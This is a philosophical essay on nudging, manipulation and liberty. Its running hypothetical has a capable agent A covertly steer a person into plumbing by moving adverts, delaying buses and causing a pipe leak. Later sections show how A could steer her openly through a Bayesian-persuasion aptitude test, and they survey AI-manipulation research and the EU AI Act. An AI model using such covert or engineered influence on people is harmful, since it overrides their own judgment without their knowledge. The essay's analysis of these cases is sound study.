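Much of the argument about steering has been about nudging. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. For example, a firm nudges its employees if it enrols them in a pension scheme by default and lets them leave easily. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that such a broad definition could include slipping valium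 into a rich, stingy uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan.

The standard example is a cafeteria whose director discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. In the school version, her friends and co-workers suggest five rules for arranging the food. The table adds a sixth that they overlooked.

| Rule for arranging the food | Does the director steer the students? |
|---|---|
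| Whatever leaves them best off | Yes, for their own good |
| At random | No |
| Whatever gets them to pick what they would choose on their own | Yes, towards what she takes their preferences to be |
| Whatever sells most for the suppliers who offer the largest bribes | Yes, for the bribes |
| Whatever makes the most profit | Yes, for the profit |
| Hot food nearest the kitchen | No |

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, concluded that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided" when people's preferences are ill-formed, as they often are, because default rules, framing and starting points will influence what they choose whatever anyone does. The cafeteria director has to put some food first. If she can't avoid influencing what the students choose, she may as well try to do them some good, since few people would prefer that she try to make them fat.

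A cafeteria manager can't avoid influencing what students choose, but she can avoid paternalism, which means acting for the students' good. For example, she can put the hot food near the kitchen to protect her back. She can't copy what the students would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the order of the food.

### Hausman and Welch's reply

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defended the distinction between influence and steering in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They compare two things an employer might do. She might set up a voluntary pension scheme, which gives her employees a new option and leaves them to judge its merits. Or she might study the flaws in how they make decisions about saving, and design a plan that uses those flaws to get them to contribute more in future. Both may benefit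 the employees, but Hausman and Welch think that the employees' choices under the designed plan reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own evaluation of the alternatives.

They concede that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid shaping it. They don't object to cooling-off periods, which counteract people's weaknesses without pushing them towards one option. They also think it matters whether a nudge makes someone's decision more distorted than it would have been anyway. In a cafeteria it may not, since the position of the dishes would have swayed some students regardless. Even then, they hold that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger claim from the same essay, that attempts to undermine someone's control over her own deliberation are at first sight "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as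 is overt coercion".

Drawing the line at deliberate steering is a good answer to the inevitability argument, because a director who must influence the students need not do so in a calculated way. It works less well for A. A cooling-off period doesn't push B if nobody knows which way she will go. But if A knows that a month's reflection will cut B's chance of becoming a plumber from 0.8 to 0.5, A can use the month to push her towards blogging.

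Hausman and Welch's treatment of persuasion has the same difficulty. They admit that someone who tries to persuade by argument may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. They think the persuader's aim still makes a huge difference, and for people it probably does, since we rarely know why we were convincing. But A would know that the smile added 20 percentage points to the chance of success and the argument added 5.

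### Orders that nobody designed

If a nudge is objectionable because it imposes someone's will, then influence that nobody planned should leave people free. Such influence is common. The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek used the term "spontaneous order" for patterns such as markets, customs and languages, which arise from many people's actions without anyone designing them. In a town where plumbers' children usually become plumbers, custom may affect a child's career more than any government does.

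Sunstein answered this point in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) by arguing that spontaneous orders nudge people too. They present options in a particular way, which shapes choices whether or not anyone intended it. Some people may still trust these orders to do less harm than officials, but relying on them wouldn't free anyone from nudges.

The answer shows that unplanned influence can be bad for B, but not that it makes her unfree. If custom keeps her out of plumbing, someone who draws the line at steering can call that unfair, or bad luck, and still deny that anybody has imposed their will on her.

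A poses a more serious problem for this position because it could rearrange the town's customs all at once. Suppose A predicts what everyone will do under the existing customs and then leaves those customs in place. Nobody designed them, but A has decided to keep them. It isn't steering anyone if it kept them out of a habit of leaving customs alone, but if it kept them because it likes the number of plumbers they produce, it is steering the whole town through inaction.

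### Intention and foresight

All this depends on the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. The best-known defence of that difference is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. An act with a bad effect is permissible, according to the doctrine, if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
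- The agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor may therefore give a dying patient morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life, but may not relieve the pain by killing her. If we count shaping B's choice as the bad effect, A may answer B's question about apprenticeships if its reason is that it answers questions honestly, but not if its reason is to fill a vacancy, because B's choice would then be the means of filling it.

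An old complaint is that agents can describe their intentions too narrowly. In an example the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed in 1967, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him have dynamite. They might claim that they only intend to clear the opening and merely foresee his death. A might similarly claim that it only intended B to read an advert. Warren Quinn (1989) proposed a better test, which is whether the agent means to involve someone in something that serves the agent's purpose precisely through her involvement. A fails this test, since moving the advert is useless to A unless B changes her mind.

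The problem is harder when A already knows how each of several acts would affect B, because the doctrine's last condition requires A to weigh the effects it foresees. Suppose speaking would give B a 0.8 chance of choosing plumbing, while silence would leave the chance at 0.3. If A decides that 0.8 is too strong an influence and says nothing, it has chosen silence because silence makes B more likely to blog. A doctor who withholds morphine to avoid shortening a patient's life isn't aiming at the patient's pain. But A can avoid one set of odds only by choosing another, so once it acts on a side effect, it begins to steer.

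We can make this more exact by writing the value that A gives each act as

V(act) = u(act) + *w* × P(plumber | act)

where u covers everything A cares about apart from B's career, and *w* is how much A wants her to be a plumber. Suppose that A values honesty, so u is 1 for telling her now, 0.8 for waiting and 0.6 for silence. If *w* is 0, A tells her, and would do so whatever the probabilities were, so it isn't steering. If *w* is −2, the values become −0.6, −0.2 and 0, and A stays silent to keep her out of plumbing.

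An A with *w* = 0 never steers B's career, but it also gives no weight to how that career turns out, even if it foresees that B would be miserable as a plumber. A reasonable compromise is to let A veto acts that would lead to disaster for B, and then choose among the rest with *w* = 0. A would still steer her away from disasters, but it would no longer pick her career. The definition of "disaster" would have to be fairly narrow, though, because if A vetoed every act except the one with the best result, it would steer her as much as before.

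### Why A's reasons matter to B

B's freedom depends on A's reasons, even though she hears the same sentence and has the same 0.8 chance either way, because A's reasons determine what it would have done if B had been different. Suppose B has a contrary sister, whose chance of becoming a plumber is 0.2 if A tells her about the apprenticeship and 0.6 if it doesn't. If A simply answers questions, it will tell both of them when they ask, and their chances will be 0.8 and 0.2. If A wants people to become plumbers, it will tell B but not her sister, and their chances will be 0.8 and 0.6. B's chance is the same in both cases, but it depends much less on B's temperament if A is steering.

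A participant in a 2022 forum discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, gave the example of a sip from a glass of water. An AI with a strict preference about everything will make the sip happen at 10:04:22 if that is very slightly better than 10:04:25. An AI with some slack in its preferences could predict the sip just as exactly and do nothing about it. Another participant wanted an AI that could manipulate people but didn't want to.

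The person who started the discussion was unconvinced. To them, it seemed meaningless to say people were in "control" if an AI could find a way, without explicit coercion, to get people to ask it to cover the universe in paperclips. That is a real worry about an AI that wants paperclips. An AI that doesn't care what people ask for could find the same method, but would have no reason to look for it.

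### Choosing at random

If A picks an act by lot, it doesn't select the act for its effect on B, so on this view she is free, although A still sets her odds. But A has to decide which options to include in the draw. If the options are "tell her" and "say nothing", B's chance of becoming a plumber is 0.55. It rises to 0.675 if A replaces "tell her" with "tell her by letter", "tell her by phone" and "tell her in person", assuming every way of telling her works equally well. A has then steered her by counting one act as three. If A uses dice and can predict them, it can also steer her by waiting to roll until they will select telling her.

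A lottery therefore avoids steering only if A draws up the list and picks the time without regard to what B will choose. If A can do that, it could probably choose an ordinary act in the same way, without a lottery.

Chance is more useful when combined with a veto. Armstrong thought that a search through possible worlds would be fairly safe if it chose at random among all the worlds that inspectors would call acceptable, because the worlds that would fool them are rare and a search favors them only if it selects for the highest score. If A likewise chose at random among the acts that would do B no serious harm, it would be unlikely to choose the one that would influence her most effectively.

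### Steering B towards her own goals

The words "for their preferences" seem to allow A to steer B towards what she herself wants. If B is trying to write a novel and asks A to hide her television, A steers her as a coach would, and it's hard to see what freedom she has lost. But if A hides the television without asking, it has substituted its judgment for hers about how to spend an evening. Hausman and Welch would object to that even if B was later grateful.

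Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Hausman argues that there is often no such judgment to consult, because people tend to construct their preferences as they choose. In his example, Mary, a borderline diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night and regrets it on Wednesday morning. She knew exactly what she was eating, and it isn't obvious why Wednesday's preference should count as more truly hers than Tuesday's. Gertrude, in *Hamlet*, is a clearer case because she doesn't know that the wine she drinks is poisoned. Telling her would help her get what she already wanted.

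Pension schemes are more like the mousse example than the wine example, because many employees have no fixed preference about saving until the default prompts them to form one. They may therefore be better off, as judged by themselves, whether the firm nudges them to save or not to save.

B is in the same position as those employees, since she is torn between two careers. She may well judge that whichever career A steers her into was right for her, so A can't use her judgment to choose between plumbing and blogging. Hausman would fall back on rough rules of prudence that suit most people, such as displaying healthier food more prominently. That is sensible for a cafeteria, but there is no such rule for choosing between plumbing and blogging, except perhaps a financial one.

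A could ask B which career she would like help with, but A can predict what answer each way of asking will get. B's request therefore excuses A only if A didn't steer her into making it.

### Acting through general rules

One possible repair is to let A affect people only through general, known rules, chosen without regard to their effects on particular people. Hayek's theory of law works in roughly this way. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) defines coercion as controlling someone's circumstances so that she has to serve another person's ends, instead of following her own plan, to avoid something worse. The career case doesn't quite fit, because A never threatens B with anything worse. But Hayek thought deception resembled coercion, because a deceiver gets someone to do what he wants by manipulating the information she relies on. A does something very similar with adverts and buses.

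Hayek thought that someone who obeys a general law, which lawmakers laid down for everyone regardless of how it would apply to her, isn't subject to another person's will. She can plan around the law, much as she plans around the laws of nature. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he compared making such laws to putting up signposts rather than ordering people which road to take.

A could follow a rule of this kind by listing every apprenticeship within ten miles, newest first, for anyone who looks. A would still be following the rule even if the list raised B's chance of becoming a plumber to 0.8 and A knew it would. The rule would forbid A from holding the listing back until a wet Monday to sway B, or delaying one bus to make B late, though A could rewrite the bus timetable for the whole town.

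The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to superintelligence in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He began with *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow precedent. It had puzzled him, because later judges ought to know more than earlier ones, and engineers are not bound by old engineering decisions. The usual defence is that precedent makes the law predictable, which allows people to plan. Yudkowsky suggested that people might similarly be better off with improved rules, which they could understand and use to shape their own futures, than with a godlike being arranging how their lives turned out.

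One reader of *Free to Optimize* commented that binding precedent also gives judges a reason to make good rules instead of favouring whichever party they like. If a good person drives negligently and hits a loathsome one, the driver should still have to pay.

Hayek thought that laws could rule instead of men partly because lawmakers don't know the particular cases to which their rules will apply. A does know them, so his argument is hard to apply to A. If A lists apprenticeships newest first instead of alphabetically because that will put plumbing in front of B, it has steered her, even though the rule is general.

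Generality does limit how many people A can steer in this way. To settle a yes-or-no choice for each of *k* people, whichever way it likes, A needs 2^*k* different outcomes to choose from. With *N* rules available, it can do this for at most log₂ *N* people, which is about 20 if it has a million rules. That is far fewer than if A could arrange a million careers one at a time. But B could still be one of the 20, and A may only need to steer one person if that person is the prime minister. A could also choose rules for their effect on totals, such as to get more plumbers, regardless of who they are.

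To prevent A from picking out individuals, we could require it to choose its rules without using what it knows about particular people, for instance by testing them on an invented population. In the 2022 discussion, someone imagined an AI that deliberately limited its ability to predict people, out of respect for those who would hate to feel that their choices were predetermined. Either measure would give A some of the ignorance that Hayek took for granted. But A would then have to stick to a good rule even when it could otherwise have foreseen that the rule would ruin B.

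### Giving A nothing to gain

The other repair is to change what A is trying to achieve. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start with a diagram of the causal paths by which an AI's act affects its score. Some of these paths may run through what they call a delicate part of the world, such as a person's preferences. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the score by other paths. To calculate these effects, A's designers hold B's preferences at what they would have been if A had done some default act, and let everything else vary with A's actual act.

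Suppose A runs a careers service and scores a point if B gets the job she wants. It can place 90% of people who want to be plumbers, but only 40% of those who want to be bloggers. If *p* is the probability that B comes to want plumbing, A's expected score is

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

If A says nothing, *p* is 0.3 and the score is 0.55. If it tells her about the apprenticeship, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.8. If it secretly arranges her surroundings, *p* is 0.99 and the score is about 0.9. With an ordinary objective, A would arrange her surroundings, because it does best when people want what it can easily supply.

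With a path-specific objective that treats silence as the default, *p* stays at 0.3 in the calculation and all three acts score 0.55. A gains nothing by changing what B wants, but it can still gain by helping her get it. If A finds more writing work and can place 60% of would-be bloggers, its score rises to 0.69.

This has the same effect as setting *w* to 0, without anyone having to ask what A intended. It also has the same weakness, because A may still change B's preferences by any amount as a side effect. Finding more writing work might make her much keener on blogging, and A would neither seek nor avoid that. The method therefore suits preferences that stay fairly stable unless someone is trying to shift them. A has no reason to arrange B's surroundings and no reason not to, so it would do so if that saved even a little electricity.

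The choice of default also affects whom A helps. Suppose A has time either to find more writing work, as before, or to improve its placement of would-be plumbers from 90% to 100%. If silence is the default, these options score 0.69 and 0.58, so A finds the writing work. If telling B is the default, *p* is fixed at 0.8, the scores are 0.84 and 0.88, and A helps the would-be plumbers. A isn't steering B in either case, but its designers decided which career A would make easier for her when they chose the default.

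## Drawing the line at the means of influence

The example of the salesman who sold B a good boiler by telling her the truth suggests judging A by how it influences B rather than by its aims. On this view, influence respects B's liberty if it works openly and through her reasoning, and infringes her liberty if it works secretly or bypasses her reasoning.

This view fits the original pair of cases well. In the two-box case, B can see what is on offer and has an excellent reason to take the $500,000. In the career case, she doesn't know that anyone is influencing her. The view also explains how A can make B less free without changing her options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A may still want B to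 be a plumber and tell her so, as long as it gives her its reasons and lets her judge them.

The hard part is saying which means count as manipulation. To compare the answers, we need to know how A turned B into a plumber. Suppose A moved an advert for a plumbing course to B's bus stop and delayed the bus so that she had ten minutes to read it. A chose a wet Monday when B was sick of her blog. A also made a pipe leak in her kitchen, having predicted that she would mend it herself and discover that she was good at it. B never found out about any of this.

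### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. It calls an influence covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

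Everything A did to B was covert in this sense, but not all of it clearly exploited a weakness. Using the wet Monday did, because B's bad mood about blogging was little evidence of whether she would like plumbing. She did, however, learn something true and relevant about herself from the leaking pipe. If every feature of B that lets A change her decision counted as a weakness, her willingness to learn from evidence would be one too, and teaching would count as manipulation whenever the pupil didn't notice it.

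The opposite problem is that some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples, including one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, but this looks like manipulation. In Klenk's own example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she sees adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

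Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim spots it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would then not be manipulating her if she saw through him. This objection is weaker, because we can say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed. The cases of Janice and Zaire are harder to answer, since the influence in them is open and works anyway.

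### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move one of another person's psychological "levers" (her beliefs, desires and emotions) away from its ideal setting. Ideally, her beliefs are true, and she attends to the ones that matter for her decision. Her desires fit what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. This definition doesn't require the manipulator to act in secret.

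In one of Noggle's examples, Jill and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about losing her job, and Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He tells her nothing false, and she can hear every word. He manipulates her by focusing her attention on something irrelevant to the decision. A did much the same by choosing the wet Monday.

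Noggle also counts it as manipulation to deliberately leave out relevant facts, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries. So if A thinks the apprenticeship matters to B's decision and keeps quiet about it to keep her blogging, its silence is manipulative. This gives A a reason to prefer speaking to silence, even though both set the odds of what B chooses.

The ideals in question are the ones the influencer believes in. Noggle defends this by comparing manipulation with lying. Someone who says what he thinks is false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat isn't lying. This view also has the advantage that A can always tell whether it is manipulating B, without first settling how much guilt or anger is objectively right.

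The drawback is that A manipulates nobody if it is sincere. If A honestly believes that B ought to be fed up with her blog, and that a wet Monday merely helps her see this, then A is moving her towards the ideal. Noggle would call this counselling, which can still be wrong for other reasons. He says the same about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears. If A had enough confidence in its own judgment, it could therefore run B's whole career without manipulating her.

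It's also uncertain whether Noggle would treat the career case as manipulation. He sets aside cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances instead of changing her from the inside, and compares the two to herding cattle and riding a horse. He had in mind people whom others had manoeuvred into having very few options. A moves only outside objects, but does so to change what B believes and wants, so it seems to be both herding and riding.

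### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that A manipulates B if A wants B to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of bringing that about without regard to whether it reveals to B any reasons to do so. He called such influence "careless", but later switched to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness to people, and manipulators are often clever and plan thoroughly.

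An indifferent A picks whichever means is most likely to work. Suppose the leaking pipe alone would give B a 0.9 chance of becoming a plumber, and the wet Monday alone would give her a 0.95 chance. The indifferent A would use the wet Monday. If the figures were reversed, it would use the pipe, but it would still be manipulating her, because it would have used the pipe even if mending it had taught her nothing. An A that cared about showing her reasons would use the pipe in both cases. So we could find out which kind of A we had by changing the figures and watching what it did, just as we could identify a steering A by seeing how it treated B's contrary sister.

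Under Klenk's definition, parents who get a toddler to bed with a game are manipulating her, and so are many officials who design nudges. Klenk accepts this, since he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But we therefore can't tell from his definition alone which manipulation infringes liberty.

The table compares the three accounts on four things A might do.

| What A does | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
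|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly shows B the advert on a wet Monday because she is fed up | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless A thinks her mood is a good guide | Manipulation |
| Secretly makes a pipe leak to show her that she is good at mending it | Hidden, but may not exploit a weakness | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Openly makes her feel guilty about blogging | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if A thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Manipulation, if A doesn't care whether the guilt shows her a reason |
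| Offers her the two boxes | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

None of the accounts clearly condemns the leaking pipe, though I doubt many people would accept someone breaking their plumbing for their own good. The view we started with does condemn it, because that view requires influence to be open as well as to work through B's reasoning. The guilt trip is open but doesn't work through her reasoning in the right way. So a defender should keep both requirements and not rely on a definition of manipulation alone.

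There may be no good definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster of features, such as secrecy and the exploitation of weaknesses, with no sharp boundary and no feature that every case shares. Manipulation may not always reduce a person's autonomy, either. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. For example, a friend might use a guilt trip to stop someone from going back to an abusive partner she has freely decided to leave. The paper also argues that claims that a technology reduces autonomy need to be tested empirically.

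### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, features that engineers might be able to measure. The paper focuses on AI systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. The careers service that scored better when B wanted to be a plumber had such an incentive. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by accident. Some incentives to influence people are also acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe.

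Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They also report a more detailed definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, inspired by criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its act will cause the result, and benefits from it.

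Ashton's definition is too broad for A. If A happens to need a plumber, even an honest answer to B's question about apprenticeships counts as intended to make B a plumber. Carroll and colleagues mention a better test, in which we change how the system's acts affect the world and see whether it changes its behaviour to keep its influence over the person. The honest A would carry on answering questions.

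Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she is aware of the influence and agrees to it, they say, the system is persuading her, and if she is aware and doesn't agree, it is coercing her. The claim about coercion can't be right, since Janice knew what Mike was doing and didn't agree to it, but he used no force or threats.

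Their argument is stronger when they ask what a person has to be unaware of for influence to be covert. She might not know how the system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or that it is there at all. B will probably never understand how A makes decisions, so if that were enough to make influence covert, A would be acting covertly even when it offered her the boxes. It seems more sensible to ask whether she knows what A has done and what it is trying to get her to choose.

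Harm is the most contentious feature, because somebody has to decide which changes in a person are bad for her. In the career case, A intended B to become a plumber and hid what it was doing, but B may be happy and prosperous in that job. If manipulation requires harm, then A didn't manipulate her. That is hard to accept if we care about manipulation because of what it does to liberty, since B had no more say than she would have had if plumbing had made her miserable.

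Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation needn't involve falsehood. Someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can tell her about real, recent plane crashes. The friend makes a mistake if she forgets about the millions of flights that landed safely. A defender of the view can say that the speaker exploited that mistake and so didn't really influence her through her reasoning. This reply leaves open whether true information can also be used to steer someone who makes no mistakes.

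### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge only wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

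If he carries out no investigation, the judge always acquits. If he carries out a perfect one, she convicts exactly when the defendant is guilty, which is 30% of the time. He does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. The chance of a flag is then

P(flag) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

When the judge sees a flag, she works out how likely guilt now is:

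P(guilty | flag) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict. (In the model, she does what the prosecutor wants when the evidence is evenly balanced. If she wouldn't, he could get almost the same result with a slightly more accurate test.) When there is no flag, she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits. So she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows 70% are innocent.

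The prosecutor can't do better than this, because a judge who reasons correctly can't be systematically misled. Her beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, she can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the time. If she insisted on 90% certainty, the limit would fall to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

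The prosecutor's test gives the judge just enough information to change her verdicts, but it doesn't make them more accurate overall. Without a test, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about all of the 40% of defendants she acquits and half of the 60% she convicts, which is also 70% overall. A perfect test would have made her right every time.

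A could do the same to B. Suppose B will become a plumber if she thinks it at least 50% likely that she would enjoy it, and she now thinks it 30% likely. A offers her an aptitude test whose result is "plumbing" for everyone who would enjoy the work and for 3/7 of those who wouldn't. A publishes these figures and admits that it wants more plumbers. B's chance of becoming a plumber rises from 0 to 60%. A has told her nothing false, hidden nothing about the test and exploited no flaw in her reasoning.

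Openness even helps A influence B here. If B didn't know how often the test gave a false "plumbing", she wouldn't know how much to believe that result, and if she thought A would say "plumbing" whatever the facts were, she would ignore the report. A has to commit publicly to an honest rule to influence her as much as it does.

The accounts of manipulation disagree about this. Susser and colleagues would have no objection, because B knows what A is doing. Klenk's account is hard to apply, because A does care whether its test reveals reasons, but only because B won't respond to anything else. Noggle might object that A left out relevant information. That objection is fair if A already knows whether B would enjoy plumbing, as a highly capable A very likely would. It is less fair to the prosecutor, who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty and has chosen not to find out.

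### A duty to tell B what she would ask

A defender of the view could accept that B is free. B understood what A was offering, could have ignored it, and did what made sense on the evidence. By her own standards, she is no more likely to make a mistake than before. She lacks information, but people often lack information without being unfree. This position is consistent, but it means that if A had enough true things to say, A could largely choose B's career, and do so openly.

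A better reply is to add a duty for A to give B the information she would ask for if she knew that A had it. She would ask whether she would enjoy plumbing, rather than ask for the result of a test that is wrong about 3/7 of the people who wouldn't enjoy it. If A tells her whether she would enjoy it, her chance of becoming a plumber drops to 0.3 and she never makes the wrong choice. A can't use the need for brevity as an excuse, because the accurate and misleading tests both give one-word answers.

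In ordinary cases, the duty would also require the charity to reveal its salaries, and anyone who talked about plane crashes to say how many planes had landed. It wouldn't require A to tell B everything A knew, which wouldn't help B. Noggle points out that people can manipulate someone by flooding her with so much irrelevant information that she can't concentrate on what matters.

But A still has to choose among useful things to say. Suppose B now thinks it 50% likely that plumbing would suit her, A can't find out for certain, and there is time for only one of two tests. The thorough test catches everyone who would suit plumbing and wrongly includes 20% of the others. The cautious test never includes anyone wrongly, but misses 20% of those who would suit it. If B follows the result,

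| Test | Chance that B becomes a plumber | Chance that she chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cautious | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.9 |

The tests are equally useful to her, so a duty to be as useful as possible doesn't determine which one A should offer. A could ask her whether she would rather risk becoming a plumber by mistake or missing her vocation, and she may well have an answer. If she has none, A has to pick, and the choice changes her chances by 20 percentage points, compared with the 60 points possible with A's original test. The duty therefore considerably limits steering but doesn't eliminate it.

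Another difficulty is that B can only ask about what has occurred to her, and A influences what occurs to her. An advert that mentions pay will make her ask about pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about nutrition labels, which are accurate but may lead people to think about health rather than taste. To be safe, A would have to work out what B would have asked before it influenced her, or include questions that someone in her position would regret not having asked.

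### Disclosure as a test

A simpler test of A's methods is whether A could still use them if they were known. We can interpret this test in several ways, and our conclusion about the career case depends on which interpretation we choose.

One version of the test is whether the influence would still work if B knew about it. The philosopher Alan Strudler thought a chain of events counts as manipulation if it affects someone only because she is unaware of it. The wet Monday might well fail this test, because B could discount her mood once she knew why A had picked that day. The leaking pipe would pass, since she would still be good at mending pipes. So would Zaire's adverts and the prosecutor's test, which both work on people who know all about them.

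Another version of the test is whether the influencer would be comfortable disclosing the influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

This test is a sensible warning sign. An AI can apply it before acting, and it doesn't need a theory of what counts as reasoning. It should stop most attempts to arrange someone's life without her knowledge, since it would be awkward to tell B, "I broke your pipe so that you would change careers." But the test depends on the conscience of whoever applies it. Mike was comfortable telling Janice that he would be sick with fear, and if A were sure it knew best, it might be equally comfortable telling B about the pipe.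 The test also gives no warning about a prosecutor who has already published his methods, since he has nothing left to disclose.

We could ask instead whether B would object if she found out. This takes the decision away from A's conscience, but A can still choose how to tell her. "I helped you find work you love" and "I broke your pipe" describe the same events, and A knows how she would react to each. It is safer to require A to disclose the facts that B would most want to know about, which brings back the duty to answer what she would ask. (Whether she would endorse the desire that A gave her is a separate matter, and belongs to the idea of freedom as authorship.)

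Actual disclosure helps B more than hypothetical disclosure, provided it comes before she decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests such disclosure with an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics, measuring shifts in their beliefs to see whether the interface can counter the chatbot's influence. Telling B how A is trying to influence her at least gives her a chance to resist, though Zaire's case suggests that knowing about an influence isn't always enough.

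Klenk worries that if we think of manipulation as hidden, governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators. This seems to be a real danger with A. B could study A's methods at length and still be unable to resist its influence, and if it led her astray, people might blame her for not paying attention.

### What European law prohibits

Lawmakers have had to choose among these tests. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits an AI system if it meets all of the following conditions:

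- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

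Because either the objective or the effect of distorting people's decisions is enough, nobody has to prove that a company intended to distort them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm this and recognize that a system may use manipulative techniques even if its provider never intended it to. They describe manipulative techniques broadly, as ones that undermine people's autonomy and free choice, but still allow lawful persuasion.

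The word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with a rule under which effects can be enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed the draft law, suggested that a system acts purposefully if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, which is the sense Carroll and colleagues gave to intent. This doesn't require the system to think like a human or its developers to share its purpose. On this reading, A acted purposefully in the career case even if its designers only wanted it to run a careers service.

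The harm condition makes sense in a law, because advertisers and teachers constantly change people's decisions and regulators need some way to pick out the cases worth pursuing. But the condition shouldn't be part of an account of liberty. Under the law, what A did with the advert, the bus and the pipe is legal if B enjoys plumbing and earns a good living, but might be illegal if plumbing ruins her back and her savings.

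The law would probably also allow A's published aptitude test. Half the people who became plumbers because of it would dislike the work, which might well be a significant harm if they had given up good jobs. But the test wouldn't have impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since each of them knew more after taking it.

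## Comparing with what would have happened without the agent

One question under the AI Act is whether a system caused someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. That comparison could by itself serve as an account of liberty. On the strict version, A respects B's liberty if B chooses what she would have chosen without A. A more lenient version requires only that B end up no worse off, by her own standards, than she would have been without A.

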